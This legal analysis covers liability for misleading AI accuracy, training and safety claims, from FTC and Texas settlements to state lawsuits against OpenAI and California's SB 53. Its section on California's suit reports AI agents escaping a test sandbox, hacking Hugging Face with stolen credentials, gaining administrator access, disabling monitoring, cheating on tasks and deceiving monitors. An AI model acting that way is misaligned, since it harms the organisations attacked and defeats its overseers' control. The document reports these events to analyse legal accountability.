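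The evidence a company needs for a claim depends on factors including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that writes "tests prove" must have at least the tests it advertises. According to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, claims about safety features need scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively. The notice also forbids companies to misrepresent the amount or type of evidence they have. But experts have not agreed on what evidence would show that a chatbot is safe, so a developer could dispute the standard of evidence as well as the facts.

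### Workado's borrowed accuracy figure

Workado's AI Content Detector highlights sentences that look machine-written. Until June 2024, the company advertised that the detector could tell AI-generated text from human writing with 98.3% accuracy and had been trained on material including blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. For about a year, Workado sold unlimited use of the detector for $49 a month.

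According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had neither built nor trained the model behind the detector, and had not tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and made it publicly available on Hugging Face. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text, but sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy there was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts.

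The FTC compared the detector to a coin toss because it caught only 53.2% of AI-generated texts. That is a little unfair, since accuracy also counts the human texts that the detector correctly clears. If the 53.2% and 74.5% figures came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector cleared about 96% of the human ones, because (53.2 + 95.8) / 2 = 74.5. A coin toss would clear half. The fairer comparison is still bad for Workado, because an accuracy of 98.3% means 17 mistakes in 1,000 texts, while 74.5% means 255, or 15 times as many.

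The FTC described in detail how Workado had misstated what its model was trained on, but charged the company only over the accuracy claim. That claim was wrong because of the training material, since a model trained only on research abstracts may not recognise a machine-written advertisement. As with Llama 4 Maverick, the score was genuine but did not reflect what customers were getting.

Under the final order of August 2025, Workado must have reliable evidence for any claim it makes about how well its detectors work. It must keep that evidence and any results that contradict its claims. It must also email its subscribers that, according to the FTC, it lacked proof for the 98% claim. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and CAIDP, wanted the order to require independent testing. In letters accompanying the order, the FTC replied that the ban on unsupported claims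 was enough.

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described another duty, which would have required Workado to post a statement of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this duty, although one of its definitions still refers to it. Customers therefore have to rely on the FTC to check the evidence. The posting duty would have been an easy and sensible remedy for a false claim that anyone could have refuted from a public web page.

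### IntelliVision's "millions of faces"

IntelliVision advertised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The FTC alleged that the company had used images of only about 100,000 people and then generated variants of them with software (*In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*). Unlike in the Workado case, the FTC charged that the training claim itself was false or misleading. The case is a close precedent for claims such as "trained only on licensed data", because a company can evidently break the law by misdescribing its training, whatever it says about performance.

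IntelliVision had also advertised training on "millions of images", and the FTC did not charge that claim separately. With 20 variants of each person, the company would have had two million images, so that claim could have been literally true even though the claim about faces was false. Similarly, a chatbot developer that created synthetic data by having a model rewrite each of 100,000 articles 20 times could not safely advertise training on two million articles.

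IntelliVision also told business customers that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. Here too, the FTC could rely on published results from an outside test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, had tested IntelliVision's algorithms. By December 2023, they were not among the 100 best on one measure, how often software fails to match two pictures of the same person.

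The charge over "zero bias" was harder, because people disagree about what bias means. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the charge without choosing a definition. He reasoned that a company that uses an ambiguous word without defining it must have evidence for every reasonable interpretation. One reasonable interpretation of "zero bias" is that the software makes errors equally often for all groups, and IntelliVision's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. Ferguson later chaired the FTC when it approved the Workado order.

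The FTC made the IntelliVision order final in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). The company must have reliable tests before it makes any claim about accuracy or bias. It must also record both the number of test images and the number of different people in them, which would prevent it from inflating its tests with variants of the same people's images.

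### Pieces and an error rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the company their patients' data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI model makes up. After an investigation, the state concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate", according to a press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024).

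Texas did not say in its announcement what the correct rate was, so this case is weaker evidence of a false claim than the two FTC cases. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately.

Still, a claim like this needs an enormous amount of evidence. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000 only if:

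(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 300,000

Checking 300,000 summaries at two minutes each would take reviewers 10,000 hours, and if they found a single severe error, they would have to check many more. The rate of severe errors also means little until the company explains what it counts as severe and whether the rate is per summary, per sentence or per word. The same software would have a much lower rate per word than per summary.

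The settlement requires Pieces to define any metric it advertises and explain how it calculated it, or to hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces must also document the type of data and models it used in training, and tell customers about known or reasonably knowable risks to patients. Rangel (2024) notes in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that these duties run through 2029 and that the state will periodically check compliance. If every system card met the first requirement, readers could compare benchmark scores much more easily.

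### Settlements without fines

Workado and IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Neither company's order required a payment, and Workado did not have to refund its subscribers. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces stressed it had not made a financial settlement.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Once a company is under a final order, it can face a civil penalty each time it breaks the order. The maximum was $51,744 per violation when the FTC announced the IntelliVision settlement. Both FTC orders last 20 years. The agency can also seek penalties for a first offence if it has sent the company a notice of penalty offences, such as the one on product claims, and the company then knowingly does what the notice describes. The FTC could send that notice to every large AI developer at almost no cost, which would make it hard for a developer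 to say it didn't know it needed evidence for its claims.

Until then, a company that exaggerates for the first time mainly risks legal fees, bad publicity and years of paperwork. Those risks may worry a small company whose customers care about one number, but they are unlikely to worry a large developer much unless private lawsuits follow.

### Cruise's half-truth about a crash

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. According to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), Cruise publicly suggested that its car had stopped on impact, and the company did not mention the dragging. The full account became public only after California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's permit.

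Companies that operate automated cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Cruise left the dragging out of those reports too. In September 2024, it agreed to pay the regulator a $1.5 million civil penalty. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Cruise kept to the terms.

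Cruise paid $2 million and admitted wrongdoing, whereas Workado, IntelliVision and Pieces did neither. The cases clearly differed in harm, but they also differed in law. The three software companies were not required to publish an accuracy figure, and they made their claims to customers. Cruise had a legal duty to report the crash, and it gave false information to officials investigating it. An AI developer could be more likely to face similar consequences for submitting a false safety report to a regulator than for putting the same false statement on its launch page.

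Even so, $2 million is a small sum for a GM subsidiary. Losing its permit to run driverless cars on California's roads probably hurt Cruise much more.

### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

Investors sued GM, Cruise and several executives in December 2023, alleging in *Shamoon v. GM* that the companies had misled them about the technology as well as the crash. Investors have to prove more than the FTC does. They must show that a defendant made a false or misleading statement with "scienter", meaning that the defendant intended to deceive or was reckless about the truth.

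In March 2025, a federal court in Michigan rejected some of the claims but let key ones proceed. It compared Cruise's public account of the crash with the regulatory record and found that the gaps were enough for the investors to allege both falsity and scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness). At this early stage, a court generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the investors had not yet proved anything.

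Cruise's executives had also called the cars "fully driverless" and said that they had "Level 4 autonomy". The court rejected Cruise's argument that the terms were interchangeable. It found that reasonable investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car, which was true, so they could not sue over it. "Level 4" is defined in a published standard by SAE, an engineering organisation. A Level 4 car handles all the driving under specified conditions, such as within a mapped area, and never needs a person to take over. The court could compare Cruise's cars with that definition, so it let the investors' claim about Level 4 go ahead.

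AI developers use similar labels. A system card might state that a model "does not reach High cyber capability" under the company's safety framework. "High" is as vague as "safe" on its own, but if the framework defines it as the ability to carry out a certain kind of attack without human help, a court could compare that definition with the company's test results. If the company knew that the model had carried out such attacks in testing, the statement would be knowingly false, and the company could not easily dismiss it as puffery.

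The comparison with Level 4 is imperfect because SAE wrote its standard for a whole industry, whereas each AI developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it. An investor would first have to establish which version applied on the day of the statement. Frameworks also contain words such as "meaningfully", which leave room for honest disagreement. A company could therefore defend a borderline classification as its opinion, though it could hardly claim to have misunderstood its own definition.

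Pao and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Cooley, advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public statements because courts are less likely to judge it against a definition. This is sensible for a company worried about being sued by investors, but it would make reports less useful. A reader learns more from "below High, as our framework defines it" than from "low cyber risk". The advice may also make it harder to satisfy the FTC. By Ferguson's reasoning, a company that leaves "low cyber risk" undefined needs evidence for every reasonable meaning of the phrase, but if it points to a clear definition, it needs evidence only for that one.

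Investors filed 16 AI-related class actions in the United States in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research figures that Pao and colleagues cite. That was 7% more than in 2024 and 129% more than in 2023, which implies 15 suits in 2024 and 7 in 2023. The numbers are too small to show much of a trend after 2024. They include all suits filed, whatever the outcome, and "AI-related" is a broader category than false claims about training or testing.

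### What the FTC has done since

FTC commissioners evidently agree that companies should not make up accuracy figures, even though they disagree about how much to regulate AI. They voted unanimously in both of the agency's cases, approving the IntelliVision complaint 5–0 under Lina Khan, a Democrat appointed by President Biden, and the final Workado order 3–0 under Ferguson, a Republican whom President Trump made chairman.

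In September 2025, the agency ordered several companies that offer companion chatbots to explain what they had told users and parents about the chatbots' features, intended audiences and possible harms. It used Section 6(b), which lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such an inquiry can lead to a case, but it is not a finding that the companies misled anybody.

There is little public sign that the FTC went further in 2026 against developers' claims about training or testing. In June 2026, Pao and colleagues surveyed enforcement and described only one FTC action, the September 2025 inquiry, though they presented their cases as a few examples. The FTC could still be investigating developers privately, but an investigation does little to deter other companies while it is secret. The agency's policy is to request evidence for advertising claims privately, and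 it rarely announces these investigations before they end.

### Which claims the law reaches

Of the four sample statements, "trained only on licensed data" is the one the FTC could most clearly challenge. It is an objective claim, and the IntelliVision case shows that the FTC will charge a false training claim as a violation in itself. A developer would need records of its licences before publishing the statement. If it had scraped the web and never checked for licences, making the claim would break the law even if nobody could identify an unlicensed page.

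The law also covers a claim that a model scored second on a public leaderboard. If the rank was wrong, the claim would be false. If the rank was right but belonged to a different version of the model, the case would resemble that of Workado, which used a real result for one kind of text to make a claim about another. Disclosing the difference in small print might not protect a company.

A developer that writes "Outside experts tested this model for biological risk before release" is claiming to have a particular kind of evidence, so it must have that evidence. If no outsider tested the model, the FTC would have a simple case. If two experts spent an afternoon testing it, the agency would have to argue that readers expected something more thorough, and it might need a survey to prove that. The claim concerns safety, so the FTC would presume it was material.

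The claim "our safest model yet" is still the hardest to challenge, but it becomes easier to challenge if the company adds numbers. Pieces called its software "highly accurate", which a court might have treated as puffery if the company had not also advertised an error rate. Similarly, if a launch page puts "our safest model yet" above a chart of refusal rates, customers may think the new model refuses more dangerous requests than its predecessors, and the company would then need evidence for that.

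A developer that uses a system card to win customers would have a weak defence if it argued that the card is a technical document and not an advertisement. The FTC's complaint against IntelliVision covered presentations to businesses considering its software, and the ban on deception applies throughout a sale. A court might treat a hospital that reads the card before signing a contract differently from a researcher who reads it out of curiosity.

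### Why smaller companies came first

IntelliVision, Workado and Pieces are much less prominent than OpenAI or Google. Agencies have not explained why they started with such companies, but the cases suggest some reasons.

All three made numerical claims or absolute ones, such as "zero" bias. Leading developers make such claims too, but they usually also describe the test and its limits. A system card might state that a model refused 98% of the requests in a named test, in English, on a certain date. That is a much narrower claim than "98% accuracy", and the developer probably has the results to back it up.

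The evidence was also easy to get. The FTC could find Workado's true accuracy on Hugging Face and IntelliVision's ranking on NIST's website. To check a claim that biologists had tested a chatbot, investigators would need contracts, test records and the right version of the model, most of which the developer would hold. The FTC can demand such material, but it first needs a reason to suspect something is wrong. It would also need staff who can tell a rushed biological evaluation from a careful one.

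Money probably matters as well. A small company may settle because fighting the government would cost more than giving up a slogan. A developer with billions in revenue can afford to argue for years over what "safe" means, and losing such a case may set a precedent that helps every other developer. An agency can reasonably begin with clear, cheap cases, but claims about biological or cyber risk, where a falsehood could do the most damage, also cost the most to investigate.

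## What do the lawsuits against OpenAI say about misleading safety claims?

In 2026, state attorneys general began suing OpenAI under consumer-protection law. Florida sued over ChatGPT in June, and eight more states did so in October. California sued on November 16 over OpenAI's tests of unreleased models. The states have not yet proved their allegations, and no court appears to have decided whether any of the OpenAI statements they challenge was misleading.

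### California and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI has acknowledged the attack at the centre of California's suit. On July 21, 2026, it announced that an agent had escaped from a sandbox, a supposedly isolated test environment, and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to hack Hugging Face (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days.

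California alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly, ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and had sandboxes strong enough to keep models from breaking out and causing damage in the real world. The complaint's introduction paraphrases these assurances but does not give their exact wording or dates, which the state will need in order to prove that they were false.

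California says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the sandbox and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The complaint lists other alleged targets, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information and OpenAI's own systems, where agents gained administrator-level access. California also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

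That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control. An agent opening a forbidden web page is much less alarming than one breaking into a health database. For the deception claim, when OpenAI learned of the escapes matters more than how many there were. OpenAI could hardly defend calling its sandboxes secure if it already knew of 40 escapes, but if it discovered all of them afterwards, they would be little evidence of whether it was honest at the time.

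The wording matters just as much. If OpenAI had written, "We monitor every test around the clock," that would be false if a third of the tests went unmonitored. If software monitored every test but missed the escape, the sentence would be literally true, and California would have to show that OpenAI knew how unreliable the software was. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure helps the state prove deception only if OpenAI knew about the weakness when it gave its assurances.

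The suit relies on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements to the public. Nuisance law lets officials sue over conduct that endangers the community, so Bonta could win on that claim without proving that OpenAI misreported anything.

Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta wants a court order against the alleged practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to Boone, he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. The complaint names two OpenAI companies, so ten misleading statements would cost them $50,000 in total if a judge counted each statement once. But judges can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court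 upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each of many thousands of communications.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed out that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) supports its point about competitors, reporting that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. But this does not answer the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own tests. If OpenAI knew that the whole industry had trouble containing agents, it had more reason not to promise containment.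 Its later reports might persuade a judge that a strict court order is unnecessary, but they don't change whether an earlier assurance was true when OpenAI gave it.

Other states may also sue OpenAI. In August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the attack and warned that the company might have broken state and federal law (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena before it sued (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state now accuses OpenAI of obstructing that investigation, but OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

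The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and its introduction does not mention SB 53, California's AI safety law. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state had said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. Constantin, citing Politico, reports that the attack also fell outside the law's enforcement rules. If California found a breach of SB 53, it could still use the law indirectly, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

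### What the tests reveal about released models

California acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards into its public models, but says the company deliberately removes or omits them while experimenting. Removing safeguards for a test is often sensible, as when outside experts try helpful-only versions. The attack therefore doesn't show that ordinary ChatGPT users ever had access to a model that would behave this way, or that any result in a system card was wrong.

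California also has to explain why the assurances mattered to the people who heard them. A student who uses ChatGPT for essays may not care how OpenAI isolates its experiments. A bank that gives OpenAI confidential documents probably does care, particularly if agents can gain administrator-level access to the company's systems. Hugging Face had more at stake than either, but it would have suffered the same attack if OpenAI had said nothing about its sandboxes.

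A victory for California could change what developers write about released models. A company might state in a system card, "We ran all hacking tests in an isolated environment under constant monitoring." This is a factual claim about how the company tested a product, and it closely resembles the assurances in California's suit.

Poor isolation can also make test results unreliable. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors. A model that reaches the internet during a test might find the answers there, and the company could then publish a score that overstates the model's ability. California does not accuse OpenAI of this in the introduction to its complaint, but a customer who learns that agents escaped from one test might reasonably ask how the company knows its other results are sound.

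### Which statements does Florida call false?

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) begins with a reference to OpenAI's web page on parental controls and the reply "Not so." It then collects examples of how OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and reliable:

- OpenAI describes safety on its website as "core to our mission".
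- It assured parents on LinkedIn that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers.
- It wrote that ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin" on realistic data-science tasks.
- Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".
- Advertisements showed ChatGPT helping people run a 2,000-acre farm, repair cars and manage their health, without disclosing that it can make mistakes.

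The data-science claim is the easiest to check, because OpenAI should have the test results behind it. But Florida's evidence of unreliability is about other subjects. Florida cites an international study in which chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of answers about world events. A model that makes mistakes about news can still be good at analysing data, so the study does not contradict OpenAI's claim.

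Florida also quotes bizarre statements by ChatGPT from a review of 47,000 conversations, such as a claim that school shootings serve the "deep state". These quotations show that ChatGPT sometimes makes outrageous errors, but not how often. If 47 of the conversations contained such an error, for example, the rate would be 0.1%.

Florida has a better argument about the advertisements. A viewer who sees ChatGPT diagnose crop problems may conclude that it does so reliably, and leaving out the error rate could make the advertisement a half-truth. The assurance to parents may be more serious because it concerns children's safety. To prove the assurance false, Florida would have to compare its exact wording with the protections OpenAI had at the time and how well they worked.

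Much of Florida's case against OpenAI does not depend on how the company advertised ChatGPT. The state objects to the chatbot's design, alleging that OpenAI made it imitate a human companion and that its memory of past conversations, which was on by default, draws users in further. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance as well as deception and fraudulent misrepresentation. The state is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman sued by Florida AG over alleged exploitation of ChatGPT users* reports that Florida has a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

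The eight states that sued in October combine similar claims. Boone writes that they accuse ChatGPT of hurting children and "deceiving adults by giving dangerous medical advice", as well as encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves or others. But if ChatGPT calls a dangerous dose safe, that doesn't mean OpenAI misreported its testing. OpenAI would have done so if it had falsely advertised that doctors had checked ChatGPT's advice on doses.

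The states also allege that ChatGPT pretends to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people and teenagers. They could argue that ChatGPT's caring manner implies that it is safe to confide in. That argument would require a very broad definition of a statement, and a defective-design claim seems a more natural way to address the harm. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model.

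### Did OpenAI cut GPT-4o's testing short?

Private plaintiffs have more directly accused OpenAI of rushing its safety testing. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. They allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Several other families and users made similar allegations in lawsuits that November.

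OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, appears to describe a much longer process. According to the card, more than 100 outside testers worked with snapshots of the model from early March until late June. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI could have given outsiders months with earlier snapshots and still left its own staff a week to evaluate the final model. The card's dates also show that outside testing continued for more than a month after the launch, so the card would not mislead a careful reader into thinking that all the testing was done beforehand.

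The families could argue that OpenAI was negligent in rushing its tests of GPT-4o, even if it never told the public how long it had tested the model. To show misreporting, they would need a statement from OpenAI that implied more testing than it had done by then.

The families also have to connect the short testing period to the harm. More time would have prevented a death only if the testers had found the problem, OpenAI had fixed it and the fix had worked for that user. The families have some evidence that longer testing would have found the problem. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness testers could easily miss if they mostly tried short ones. OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. In its answer to the suit, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than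 100 times.

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

The claims in these suits require different kinds of proof. The table gives the general rules, though details vary from state to state.

| What the plaintiff must show | Deception claim by a state | Fraudulent misrepresentation | Negligence or defective design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement or misleading omission | Yes | Yes | No |
| It was false or misleading when made | Yes | Yes, and the speaker knew or was reckless | No |
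| It was material | Yes | Yes | No |
| Somebody relied on it | No | Yes | No |
| The conduct caused harm | Only to recover people's losses | Yes | Yes |

A state could seek a penalty over an assurance that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers without finding a parent who had believed it, as in an FTC case. To prove fraud, Florida would normally need evidence that OpenAI knew the assurance was false or didn't care whether it was, and that someone relied on it and was harmed as a result. A negligence claim could succeed even if the child's parent had never seen the assurance, but it would not establish that OpenAI had misreported anything.

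A jury award or a settlement may therefore reveal little about whether a company's reports were honest. The public would need to know which claims succeeded, and a settlement usually doesn't establish that.

### Puffery, free speech and warnings

OpenAI could call several of Florida's examples puffery. "Core to our mission" is too vague to measure, and few customers will believe they have a team of people with doctorates in their pocket. The defence would work less well for a promise of "constant oversight", because records can show whether anyone was watching. "Secure" is harder to classify. An ordinary reader may take it as general reassurance, but an engineer who reads that a sandbox is isolated will expect it to have no usable route to the internet.

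The First Amendment protects much of what companies say about AI, including opinions about its future, but not false or misleading advertising. OpenAI might argue that a statement about its research is part of a scientific or political debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about Nike's public defence of working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The court treated Nike's factual claims as commercial speech, partly because they concerned its own operations and were meant to keep customers buying. OpenAI's assurances about its test environments look similar, though a research paper for other scientists would be easier to defend than a page for customers.

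OpenAI could also argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at an early stage of a suit against the companion-chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. The ruling let most of the claims proceed but did not settle the question. The speech argument also matters more for suits about harmful answers than for those about OpenAI's own marketing.

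Warnings may be OpenAI's strongest defense. ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, and system cards describe many of its failures. In a separate case in May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can produce false information. But Walters sued for defamation, and the journalist had not believed the answer. A parent who trusts a safety advertisement is in a different position and may never read a system card.

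OpenAI's general warnings may even help California. The state points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports its argument that OpenAI understood the danger. The warnings could also be half-truths if OpenAI knew that some of its own agents had already escaped but told the public only that AI agents might hack computers.

### Is Altman personally liable?

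To hold an executive liable for a company's false statements in a consumer-protection case, plaintiffs generally have to show that the executive took part in the deception or had authority to control it, and knew or should have known about it. Florida alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies, chose which features to put into production, and approved or directed the deceptive conduct. If he only approved a feature, that would support the design claims more than the claim that he misled anyone.

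Florida's clearest example of a statement by Altman himself is his promise of "Ph.D. level experts", which is also one of the easiest to dismiss as puffery. An internal message showing that he approved a specific safety claim he knew was false would be much stronger evidence. Altman lives in California, so he may also argue that a Florida court has no power over him personally. Florida anticipates this argument by alleging that he directed and benefited from conduct that reached its residents.

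California has not named any executive as a defendant. But its complaint lists 100 unidentified defendants, a common practice in California that lets a plaintiff add people or companies later, so Bonta could still try to add individuals if the evidence points to them.

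## What do California's and New York's frontier AI laws forbid developers to misstate?

California and New York have each passed a law that forbids AI developers to make false statements about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both apply only to the most powerful models and the most severe dangers, so they don't cover most of what a company claims about a chatbot, including its benchmark scores.

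### Who has to publish what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", defined as those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is about 30 times the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Reaching it with DeepSeek's efficiency, at the chip rental price DeepSeek assumed, would cost about $160 million. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

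A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework on ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. Before 2026, a company that broke a promise in its framework mainly risked criticism, but now California can seek a penalty. The company may still change its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

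A developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only give a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far third-party evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card that contains all this is enough. A model used only inside the company needs no public report, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

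Companies may redact secrets from these documents, but they may not falsify anything. For example, a developer could black out a pathogen's name in its card but could not change "gave substantial help" to "gave no help". The developer must keep the full text, so the attorney general could later compare the two versions.

SB 53 sets no minimum amount of testing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the bill prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* criticises the law for this, and for allowing companies to release models that fail their own safety tests. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited such releases, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, a developer could truthfully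 report that its model had failed every test and still release it, unless its own framework prohibited the release.

The developer therefore largely decides which commitments the state can enforce against it. A company breaks the law if it promises that outsiders will test every model and then skips one, but probably not if it promises only to "consider" outside testing and never arranges any.

### Two bans and an exception

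California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to the documents that SB 53 requires, so both can cover launch pages, interviews and social media posts. The word "misleading" covers half-truths. The law does not define "materially".

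It does define catastrophic risk, and narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
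- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53 would not cover a company's false claim that its chatbot never encourages suicide. Even if the chatbot had harmed hundreds of people, it would have harmed them one at a time, and not in any of these three ways. For the same reason, the law would not cover most of the statements in Florida's suit against OpenAI. It would cover a false claim about whether a model can attack a power grid on its own, but a false claim about how much the model helps a human hacker seems to fall outside the definition. The state could still challenge the second claim if it misdescribed how the company had followed its framework.

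Neither ban covers a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer wrongly says that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. If it had tested the model carefully with outside biologists and believed the results, the exception would protect it. If its executives sincerely believed the claim but nobody had tested it, the claim would be in good faith but probably not reasonable. If the executives had read a contrary report from their own testers, the developer would have trouble meeting either condition.

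A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* guessed that a state would find it hard to disprove good faith and reasonableness in court. Good faith probably is hard to disprove, because it concerns what people believed. But the attorney general only has to disprove one of the two, and test records can show whether a belief was reasonable. Another commenter worried that companies would avoid discussing catastrophic risk altogether. They can avoid it in a podcast, but large developers must address it in their transparency reports.

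Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A hospital that relied on a false system card would have to sue under another law. Besides false statements, the penalties apply when a developer fails to publish or submit a required document, report a serious incident, or follow its own framework. As with the Unfair Competition Law, the total would depend on how a court counted violations.

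SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers. The law also forbids a well-funded start-up with little revenue from lying about catastrophic risk, but it provides no penalty if the start-up does. California might be able to use the Unfair Competition Law instead, because SB 53 leaves the state's other remedies in place.

### The four statements under SB 53

SB 53 would not cover a false claim that a model was "trained only on licensed data", because copyright has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. That claim falls under AB 2013. SB 53 would cover a false claim that the company had removed research on dangerous viruses from the training data so that the model could not help make a weapon, because that is a statement about managing catastrophic risk.

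The claim **"scored second on a public leaderboard"** is also outside the law, even if a different version of the model earned the score. But some benchmarks measure dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a score of 90% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in web applications. OpenAI used that score in deciding how dangerous the model was. If a company reported 60% instead of 90% to avoid a higher danger rating, it would be misstating how it applied its framework.

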